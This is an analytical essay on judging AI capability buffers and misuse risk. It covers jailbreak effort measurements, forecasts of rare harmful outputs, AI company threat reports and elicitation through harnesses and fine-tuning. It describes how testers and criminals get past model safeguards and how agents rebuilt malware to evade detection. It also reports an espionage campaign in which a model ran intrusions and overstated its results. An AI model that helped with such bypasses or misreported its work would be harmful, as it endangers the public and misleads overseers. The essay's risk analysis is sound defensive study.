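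A linear classifier multiplies each number in its input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and assigns a category based on whether the total is above or below a threshold. For a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels, the input has *d* = 10,000 numbers. The image corresponds to a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions, where a flat boundary separates the two categories. The distance from the point to the boundary is *r*.

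Somebody who knows the weights can push the image straight at the boundary, so a disturbance of size *r* is enough to change the category. A random push goes mostly sideways. To see how much of it is useful, take a random push of length 1. It has *d* components at right angles to one another, and by Pythagoras their squares add up to 1. No direction is special, so the square of the component that points at the boundary is 1/*d* on average, and the component itself is typically about 1/√*d*. A push of length *t* therefore covers a distance of about *t*/√*d* toward the boundary. Setting this equal to *r* gives

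*t* ≈ *r*√*d*

With *d* = 10,000, a random disturbance must be about 100 times as large as a chosen one to cause a failure. A tester who measured the margin only with random noise would overstate the margin against a chosen disturbance by the same factor.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives this result for linear classifiers. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to classifiers with curved boundaries, as long as the curvature is small enough, and found that their estimates matched the behavior of deep neural networks on images. They also analyzed an intermediate case in which the searcher can choose freely within *m* dimensions picked at random. The factor then falls to √(*d*/*m*), so controlling 1% of the dimensions reduces it from 100 to 10.

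Trying more random directions also narrows the gap, but slowly. Among a billion random directions, the best has a component of about 6/√*d* toward the boundary, so the necessary push is still about 16 times as large as the deliberately chosen one. A searcher who can read the classifier's exact score can change one pixel at a time, record how the score changes, and work out every weight in about 10,000 trials. They can then push in exactly the right direction. A searcher who sees only the final category learns less from each trial. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that finding the worst disturbance requires full knowledge of the classifier, which a searcher may not have in practice.

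The factor of √*d* does not carry over to capability buffers, because it depends on a common unit for all disturbances, a known number of dimensions and a nearly flat boundary. A prompt, a software tool and a round of extra training have no common unit of size, and nobody knows how many independent ways there are to elicit an ability from a model. Developers' testers also write prompts deliberately instead of using random noise, so the margin they measure probably lies between the margin for random disturbances and the margin for chosen ones, as in the intermediate case.

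The classifier's tester also knows which boundary matters. With an unlisted harm pathway, the developer does not.

The ordering does carry over, because the smallest disturbance that causes a failure across all directions can't be larger than the smallest one in a randomly picked direction. A record of uneventful ordinary use will therefore tend to overstate incidental protection against a searcher, though the mathematics doesn't determine by how much. The record of ordinary bombing would have done the same at the Möhne dam.

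### Forecasting what chance will find

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied the AI version of a chance encounter. A developer may test a model on a few hundred or a few thousand queries before release, which is too few to reveal some rare failures. The researchers wanted to predict those failures from tests in which none had occurred.

Their method relies on the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behavior. A model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 looks perfectly safe in a single test, but its elicitation probability for that request is 1 in 10,000. Because these probabilities differ from query to query, the chance that at least one of *n* answers shows the behavior is

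1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

which is the opening formula without the assumption that every exposure is equally dangerous. Small values add up. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 20,000, the behavior is more than 99% likely to appear at least once. Jones and colleagues likewise found that the combined risk could be high when no single query was likely to succeed.

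Much of the risk often comes from the few worst queries, so the researchers forecast how bad the worst query would be in a larger sample. They used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They converted each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities. For a broad class of distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a given score falls linearly at high enough scores. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

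Suppose the worst query in a typical 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in a typical 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁵. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, a ratio of 5/6. Extending the fitted line applies the same ratio to every further tenfold increase in queries, which gives an exponent of about 4.2 for 10,000 queries and 3.5 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore succeed about once in 3,000 attempts, even though no query in the test came close to that rate.

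To check such forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, because they could calculate that without sampling the model thousands of times.

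The forecasts were useful but rough. They came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which assumed the scores followed a bell curve, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

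The method also worked fairly well on misaligned behavior, such as a model choosing the option that gave it more power, when the researchers varied the instructions that assigned the model its job. Those tests used multiple-choice questions with two options, and a model may behave differently when left to act.

The misuse experiments simulated malicious users, but each query was drawn independently from the same source, without using the answers to earlier ones. Raising the number of queries from 900 to 90,000 therefore tests scale, not deliberate search. Jones and colleagues describe these adversaries as non-adaptive and warn that real ones may adjust their queries to the model, in which case the test queries no longer represent the later ones. They add that developers who search for rare behaviors during testing may find something too rare ever to come up in practice, or look in the wrong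 place and miss what matters.

The method also can't identify unmodeled pathways, because researchers must name a behavior before they can measure its elicitation probability. It can show that a danger they have already named is more or less common than it seemed.

Research since then has mainly improved the estimates for a given supply of queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a version of the opening formula. If a single query stays below a chosen danger level with probability *P*, then the probability that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is 1 − *P*ⁿ. The researchers estimated *P* from 30% of 7,725 queries and used it to predict the risk in the other 70%. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead changes the model, training it further so that its worst risk scores become easier to extrapolate. Rare events remain hard to estimate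 even without an adversary. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's method of simulating a model's deployment loses resolution when the behavior is rare enough.

Forecasting the behavior of an adversary who reads each answer before writing the next query is a different problem, and follow-up work seems to have done little on it. Such a forecast needs some account of what the adversary wants and can learn, and terrorism analysts have argued about how to provide one since the attacks of September 11, 2001.

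### Concentrate or spread

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compared how best to protect several sites against chance and against an opponent. They found that against chance, a defender should concentrate the budget on the sites where it reduces expected damage the most, but against an opponent, the defender should spread the budget to make the most vulnerable sites less vulnerable.

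Suppose two sites, A and B, would each suffer 100 units of damage if struck with no defense. The defender has a budget of 100, and each unit spent at a site prevents one unit of damage there. A storm will strike exactly one site, A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. Each unit spent on A reduces the expected damage by 0.6, and each unit spent on B reduces it by 0.4, so the defender should spend everything on A. That leaves expected damage of 0.4 × 100 = 40.

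An opponent would attack B and do 100 units of damage. To limit the worst an opponent can do, the defender has to make an attack on either site do the same damage, 50 units.

| Spending on A and B | Expected damage from the storm | Damage if an opponent hits the weaker site |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 and 40 | 48 | 60 |

The last row shows the budget divided in proportion to the storm risk. Golany and colleagues describe proportional division as common practice, and it matches neither of their solutions. In this example it is second best in both columns.

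Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, work out the general pattern. With a single kind of resource, the best defense against chance can give every site either full protection or none, except for at most one site that is partly protected. Against an opponent, all the sites that receive any resources have the same remaining damage, and the defender allocates nothing to sites that were already below that level.

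Both solutions assume that the defender knows every site. If the defender has overlooked a third site, C, where a storm strikes one time in a hundred and does 100 units of damage, the oversight adds about 1 unit to the expected damage from storms. Dividing the budget between A and B is a sensible precaution against an opponent who knows only those two sites, but an opponent who finds C can do 100 units of damage there however the budget is divided.

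An opponent may also change their effort in response to the defense, which a storm cannot do. *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007) models both threats and finds that more spending on defense can lead an attacker either to try harder to offset the lower chance of success or to give up because the attack is no longer worthwhile. If the defense deters them, an opponent may therefore be less dangerous than the worst-case column suggests.

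### Attackers who learn before they choose

An attacker may investigate before choosing a plan. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with two invented plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can concentrate on one plan and reduce the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget and reduce the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

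If the attacker has to choose on those odds alone, he picks B. Concentrating on B then saves an expected 540,000 lives (0.6 × 900,000), compared with 480,000 (0.6 × 800,000) from splitting.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 60% he learns that it would, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he switches to A, which still has a 30% chance. Concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives, as before. Splitting now saves

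(0.6 × 800,000) + (0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000) = 576,000

so the better defense has changed, although the defender's own information has not. The research also makes the attacker more dangerous. With no defense at all, expected deaths rise from 600,000 to 720,000.

As with the lock, this depends on how much the research reveals. Suppose it could only move B's chance to 80% or 40%, and A's to 35% or 25%. The attacker would choose B whatever he learned, so concentrating on B would be right. Ordinary risk analysis fails in the example only when the attacker can learn something that changes his choice.

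Brown and Cox add that a better-informed attacker can be good for the defender. If he can research both plans, he will sometimes discover that neither would work and call off the attack, so the probability of an attack falls to 72%. They call this the lowest-risk case, but on their own numbers only the probability of an attack is lowest. Every attack he launches now succeeds, so expected deaths without any defense are again 720,000, more than if he had known nothing.

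An attacker may also learn from the defender's analysis. Suppose the defender ranks five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because he expects defenses there, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. He chooses the third, so the ranking turns out to be wrong because he took it into account. Another attacker might trust the defender's expertise and choose whatever the analysis rates most likely to succeed. Any ranking, even a random one, would then turn out to be correct. A published threat model could in principle have either effect on a malicious user of an AI model.

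The record of past attacks can mislead for a related reason. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, type A attacks have succeeded 46% of the time and type B attacks only 11%, so the defender strengthens the defenses against A. But A's overall success rate was higher only because elite attackers carried out most of the A attacks, while poorly trained attackers carried out nearly all of the B attacks. Type B was easier for both groups. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their A attacks and 91% of their B attacks, and poorly trained attackers succeeded in 5% of their A attacks and 10% of their B attacks. Strengthening the defenses against A therefore pushes attackers toward B, which roughly doubles their success rates.

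Brown and Cox were criticizing the position of Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), who defended in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by its consequences. They considered expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of risk, and thought that basing probabilities on current knowledge was not fundamentally different for terrorism than for natural or engineered hazards.

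Ezell and Collins, who also worked on that research, answered the criticism in a letter. Brown and Cox quote its main objections in their response, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins argued that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack, that Ezell and colleagues had already identified the method's limitations, and that nobody had shown that lessons from toy examples would scale to real risk analysis.

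The objection about toy examples only partly succeeds. As Brown and Cox reply, one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and theirs does show that a probability based on the defender's information can recommend the wrong defense. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice or how much is lost when it does. In their main example, the wrong defense saves 36,000 fewer lives than the possible 576,000, a loss of about 6%.

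The point about analysts is stronger. Probability theory allows an analyst to include an attacker who does research, and the calculation of 576,000 lives is an ordinary expected value. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and argue that they should. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) proposes a model of bioterrorism in which terrorists can observe a country's vulnerabilities. *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods* (Merrick and Parnell, 2011) compares several methods on the problem of screening shipping containers for radiological material. Some methods treat the terrorists' decisions as uncertainties for the defender, and others treat them as choices by the attacker.

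The remaining dispute is about attackers who know something the analysts do not. Brown and Cox say that analysts cannot take such knowledge into account because, by definition, they lack it. The letter had pointed to a US government system for predicting crises, with standards of 80% accuracy and 70% precision. Brown and Cox reply by citing an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could nearly meet those standards, mainly by assuming that existing conditions would continue. Such a model misses every new outbreak of conflict.

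Brown and Cox recommend planning for a range of probabilities that the attacker might hold, and choosing the defense whose worst expected result within that range is least bad. This helps when the defender doesn't know which attack the attacker will prefer, but it still requires a list of the possible attacks. They also suggest making the system more resilient, for example by asking how a power grid would cope with losing certain substations, whatever the cause. A defender can do this without knowing how an attacker would cause the damage, but must still have thought of the damage itself.

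## What malicious users search for and what they find

A user who asks an AI model for help with a nerve agent is asking about a danger the developer has already listed. The model refuses, and the user may then look for a way around the refusal. Another user may discover that the model is good at a kind of harm the developer never considered, and the model may not refuse to help with it. Only the search for harms nobody has assessed bears directly on unmodeled pathways, though discussions of misuse often conflate the two searches.

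Someone attacking a safeguard also gets immediate feedback, because he can see whether the model has answered. A criminal has no such sign that a pathway is unlisted, and he probably doesn't care whether a company has written down what he is doing. He wants money or access to a network and tries whatever helps, so he will find an unlisted pathway only if one happens to serve that aim.

### Ways round a safeguard

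A jailbreak is a way of making a model answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of such requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report compares expert attacks that sought answers about biological misuse from two models released six months apart. The attack on the earlier model took 10 minutes, and the attack on the later one took more than seven hours. By the time it published the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had examined.

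Part of the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours comes from a difference in the task. For the earlier model, the expert found and applied a vulnerability that was already public, while for the later one, the testers had to develop a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It also cautions that getting a model to answer does not show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

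The improvement was uneven across types of harm. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the effort needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The UK AI Security Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a company puts into them.

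Tests from 2026 had similar results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of attacks involving chemical, biological or cyber harm. The testers failed to break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000. They did break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and the costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than 100.

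In all these tests, the searchers knew which requests the model was supposed to refuse. The results show how quickly skilled people can get past a safeguard when they have a clear target and can see the outcome of each attempt. They can't show how many harms are missing from the developers' lists. But they suggest that few safeguards might block such a harm, because some, such as separate models that monitor conversations, cover only one category of request. An unlisted harm has no filter of its own, so the only protection against it is whatever the model's general training to refuse harmful requests happens to provide.

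### What detected misuse consists of

Evidence about what malicious users search for comes mainly from threat reports in which AI companies describe users they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases involving social engineering, covert influence, cyber threats, scams and deceptive employment schemes. The October edition described people adding AI to their existing workflows rather than building new ones around it. One example was a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted to make fewer errors.

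The February 2026 edition was similar. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists romance scams, fake legal services, influence campaigns and a state-linked harassment effort, and describes the fraud and influence operations as following long-standing tactics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) includes large-scale extortion, a North Korean employment fraud, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills.

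The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes the cyberattacks as "familiar", and none of them depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. They differed from earlier attacks in needing less labor. Single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel, and some breaches took two or three hours. In a fraud case, a Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic saw a much larger scale in this case but no new method of misuse.

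A familiar kind of attack can still involve a new discovery. One Chinese-speaking espionage group had Claude hunt around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network appliances, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, to break into at least four sites. These people searched deliberately and found unlisted weaknesses in other people's software, but AI companies had long expected the harm pathway, in which a model helps an attacker find a flaw and exploit it.

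In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared the users' actions with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and all 13,873 recorded actions fitted a category in it. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered.

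The perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to the catalogue. A method that records actions by catalogue entry is also poorly suited to recording an action with no entry. The numbers are therefore better evidence that familiar techniques dominate than that unfamiliar ones are absent.

### Cases at the edge of the lists

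Most of this misuse, including fraud, influence operations and surveillance, has no threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and therefore no capability buffer. The policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. But the other harms are not really unmodeled, because Anthropic forbids them in its usage policy and has investigators who look for them. It chose not to give them a buffer, which is defensible in a policy about catastrophes.

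Conventional weapons come closer to being an unmodeled pathway. In its 2026 report, Anthropic calls the use of Claude to write software for missiles, armed drones and other munitions a new category of misuse, identified since November 2025. Four of the six cases it describes involved weapons software, and the other two involved procurement or intelligence gathering. The company developed new evaluations of these abilities alongside the report and had only recently launched filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives. Its usage policy already prohibited weapons design, but users seem to have been getting this kind of help before the company had properly measured how much the model could give.

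Two of the biological cases show a different gap, in what Anthropic's biological filter was designed to block. One researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides and a system for optimizing them. Another redesigned toxins by computer for a national research program and asked Claude to keep the descriptions vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this work through because Anthropic built it to keep novices from obtaining known, potentially catastrophic weapons. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such compounds can become painkillers. It banned the accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for the toxin work.

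The company's policy does have a threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, so someone had considered how a new toxin could become a weapon, but the filter covered less than the threat model. It is hard to find a case in these reports where nobody had thought of the harm. In most of the gaps, a company forbids a use without measuring it, or measures an ability without filtering for it.

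### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI misuse helps test which harm pathways should count as "unmodeled". In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

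Human operators picked the targets. Claude then mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in. Claude then tested stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

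The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and most of its own programming went into connecting them to Claude. The operators had to check Claude's results because it claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries.

Little in the campaign would have been new to someone writing a threat model. States were hacking into foreign networks long before language models existed, and the campaign followed standard steps. Anthropic was already assessing cyber operations under its policy at the time, though the policy set no formal threshold for them. When it announced the campaign, Anthropic said its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months. It had expected further progress but was struck by how quickly this had happened at scale.

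The campaign can be called partly unmodeled because of how its steps fitted together. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum score on their 100-point risk scale, although it had used only 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used. Unlike those accounts, the group used an AI agent that chained the stages together and decided on its own what to do next, and ATT&CK has no entry for that. A defender who checked the techniques one at a time would have missed what made the group dangerous, much as a designer who calculates two buckling loads separately misses their interaction.

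That is a fair criticism of the catalogue. It has less force against the AI companies, which had been measuring for some time how well models carry out long tasks on their own. The campaign looks more like a listed danger that appeared earlier than expected, which makes it a weak example of a pathway nobody had considered. Capability buffers exist for that situation, and there was none here, so the case is a good argument for giving listed dangers a margin.

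### What the reports leave out

Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they publish only some of that. In its 2026 report, Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Selecting cases this way probably makes detected misuse look more inventive than it usually is.

Detected cases may underrepresent misuse through unlisted pathways, because investigators most easily find what their filters are set to detect. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic discovered a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic offers no service only because it followed up on that request. A request on an unlisted pathway might trigger no filter and start no investigation. The dating-app conversations looked like ordinary role-play,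 and no single exchange showed the deception or the money.

Companies also can't see what happens after a user leaves. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so banning his account did not stop it.

The scarcity of unlisted pathways in the reports is therefore weak evidence that malicious users have found none. It is somewhat better evidence that they have found none that cause frequent, large-scale damage, because victims may complain even if no AI company noticed anything. Those complaints would count as evidence only if someone traced the damage back to a model.

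### Displacement

Guarding a listed pathway can make an unlisted one relatively attractive. Suppose an attacker can cause some harm with one hour of work by a listed pathway or five hours by an unlisted one. He uses the listed one. The developer then adds a safeguard that raises the listed pathway to 40 hours, so the attacker switches to the unlisted one and needs only five. Testing the safeguard alone would show a fortyfold improvement when the real one was fivefold.

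The earlier results on dividing a defensive budget support the same conclusion, since an opponent attacks where the defense is weakest. But the attacker in the example is still worse off after switching to the unlisted pathway than he was before. That pathway has become easier only relative to the defended ones, and he has to know that it exists.

In the cases Anthropic describes, people blocked by one model mostly turned to another. The operators of the platform for life scientists built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. Switching is easy for people who already use several models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026)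 notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation.

There is less evidence of displacement from one kind of harm to another. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he turned to claims from anonymous sources, a milder version of the same operation. The toxin research went largely unfiltered while the virus research met strong filters, but nothing suggests that the toxin researchers had first tried to work on viruses and been turned away.

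Displacement can also leave people with less useful help. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters confined the work to Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The company was assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment is consistent with what it knew of those models' limited abilities in biology.

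How much displacement occurs probably depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants money can switch from one fraud to another, including one that no company has listed, but someone determined to cause a pandemic has very few other routes.

### Copying

A user who discovers a weakness in an AI model can share it with others who use the same model. If a jailbreak takes seven hours to develop and ten minutes to apply, a thousand people who share it spend about 174 hours between them, compared with 7,000 if each had to develop it alone. Structural weaknesses don't spread this way, since wind that exposes a weakness in one bridge doesn't put other bridges in greater danger.

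Some groups look for a technique that works and then reuse it. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes an AI developer that was trying to harvest Claude's reasoning as training data for its own model. The developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The great majority failed, and it used the successful techniques in a much larger campaign. A Russian-speaking criminal group found one way into an AI vendor's systems and repeated it, with slight changes, against about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. The group was trying to reach a pre-release Claude model but never did.

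Methods have also spread between groups. Anthropic found that by September 2026 the method it had documented in the 2025 espionage campaign had spread, in less than a year, to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Not all of this spread is copying. Some groups built their own frameworks and others downloaded public ones that do much the same job, so several may have arrived at a fairly obvious idea independently.

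A developer can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic reports large covert distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, and notes that Google published its own tracker of the practice earlier in 2026. According to Anthropic's research, a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, and it does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, which is a reason to treat its account with some caution. If the finding is right, a harm pathway that nobody had listed could survive in a copy that the original developer can neither monitor nor withdraw.

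Copying matters most for pathways that are hard to find. Most searchers may fail, but if one succeeds and shares the pathway, the others can use it too. Wide sharing also gives the developer a better chance to notice the pathway and respond.

### The cheapest known route

The main objection to this argument is that attackers have little reason to explore. Somebody who can already steal money with phishing messages gains nothing by looking for a harm that no company has thought of, and most such searches would fail. The threat reports largely support this. In the cyber cases, attackers kept returning to stolen credentials, unpatched devices and phishing because these still work. When a safeguard does block them, the next easiest option is usually to switch to a more permissive model, and most of the recorded displacement took this form.

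Many harms also need things that a model cannot supply. A cell in northern Yemen used several instances of Claude at once to write and review guidance software for rockets, but it already had the hardware and expertise to go with it. The cell also needed a rocket for each test. When it test-fired a guided rocket, the test appears to have failed, and within hours the engineers asked Claude why. The researchers working on viruses needed laboratories and, in some cases, live animals. Even propaganda needs an audience, and most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement.

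The objection is much weaker for software, where a trial may take minutes and the result is clear. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. Whenever one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware, repeating the process until none detected it. This process requires no materials or laboratory that would slow it down. As models take over more of the labor, searches that once took too much work become worth trying.

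The objection also describes typical attackers, but a single atypical one could make a rare discovery. The British government spent two years breaking model dams to find out how to breach a real one, which few people would have done. State-backed groups, which have the staff and patience for that kind of work, appear repeatedly in the 2026 cases. The ones that companies have caught so far were using AI to pursue aims their governments already had. If a state-backed group finds a new kind of harm, it may well keep the discovery secret, which would slow copying but also make the pathway harder for anyone else to notice.

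## New elicitation techniques after an assessment

Attackers may have little reason to explore, but many other people work on finding out what a model can do. Programmers want it to finish longer jobs, and researchers want higher scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Most of these people mean no harm, but their work is still adversarial search, and malicious users can adopt whatever they find.

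### How a finished model improves

A model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, normally stay the same after release, but what the model can do with them depends on how people use it. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) sorted the techniques then available for improving a trained model into five types. For example, a user can write a better prompt by including a few solved examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. A programmer can give the model tools such as a calculator or web browser, or have it produce a hundred answers and pick the best. Someone with access to the parameters can also train the model a little further on well-chosen data, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost.

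The remaining type is a scaffold, or harness, which is a program that runs the model in a loop, stores notes for it and divides a job among several copies. It can help a great deal even if the model gets no better at any single step. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the task with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the harness catches every error and allows one more try at each failed step, and the second try is independent of the first, each step succeeds 1 − 0.2² = 96% of the time. The probability of completing the task rises to 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

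OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a search of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, and OpenAI was puzzled by how badly GPT-5.6 Sol did at them. Its staff examined the model's attempts and noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells the model and so had an interest in a higher score, but it wasn't looking for anything dangerous.

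AI models can do some of this work too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models wrote harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model whose parameters stayed fixed. The paper reports that the harnesses GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself helped somewhat and those that stronger models wrote helped much more, though a wide range of designs failed on some problems. This limits an assessment, because a developer can't test a model today with a harness that a stronger model will write next year.

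### What a failed test can rule out

A model that fails a task in a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found how to elicit it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper one.

The main example concerns buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. After another team gave the same model a new harness, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

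Barnett and Thiergart accept a lower standard for misuse, where evaluators only need to be better than attackers at finding a model's dangerous capabilities, rather than find everything it could ever do. Evaluators have some advantages, since they can fine-tune a model (train it further for a purpose) or work with a version that has not learned to refuse. But Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out the model's full capabilities. They especially doubt that evaluators could match a state, or anyone once the model's parameters are public.

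OpenAI tried something close to this standard before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a capable attacker would and fine-tuned the model to be as good as they could make it at biological threats, with web browsing, and at hacking exercises. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3, a model OpenAI already placed below its "High" threshold in both fields.

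That is much better evidence than an ordinary failed test. It gives good reason to think that fine-tuning with 2025 methods would not have brought gpt-oss above either threshold. It isn't an upper bound, because it covered only two fields, could not include later techniques, and was OpenAI's assessment of its own product.

Other attempts to get more out of a model have also gained little. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, compared its own fairly simple harnesses with Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialized programming products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product did better, at least with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of its computation allowance on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed in one benchmark,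 but that doubling the allowance made almost no difference.

However hard evaluators try, they can't prove that a model has no hidden capabilities, just as inspectors can't prove that a bridge has no hidden cracks. That fact alone is little help to a developer choosing a buffer, who needs to know how far above the measured level a model might go. The evidence on that varies a great deal by task and technique.

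### Enhancements converted into training compute

Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to put such gains on a common scale. They had already drawn the practical conclusion that developers should treat measured capability as a lower bound and keep a safety buffer above it. To see how large a buffer might need to be, they asked how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement as an enhancement. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with the enhancement as a model trained with compute *C*′ performs without it, then

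compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

For example, one group had a model with 6 billion parameters write 100 solutions to each mathematical word problem, and trained a second copy to pick the best. This did better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to at least a 26-fold increase in training compute. The extra training took only about 0.05% as much compute as the original training, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute.

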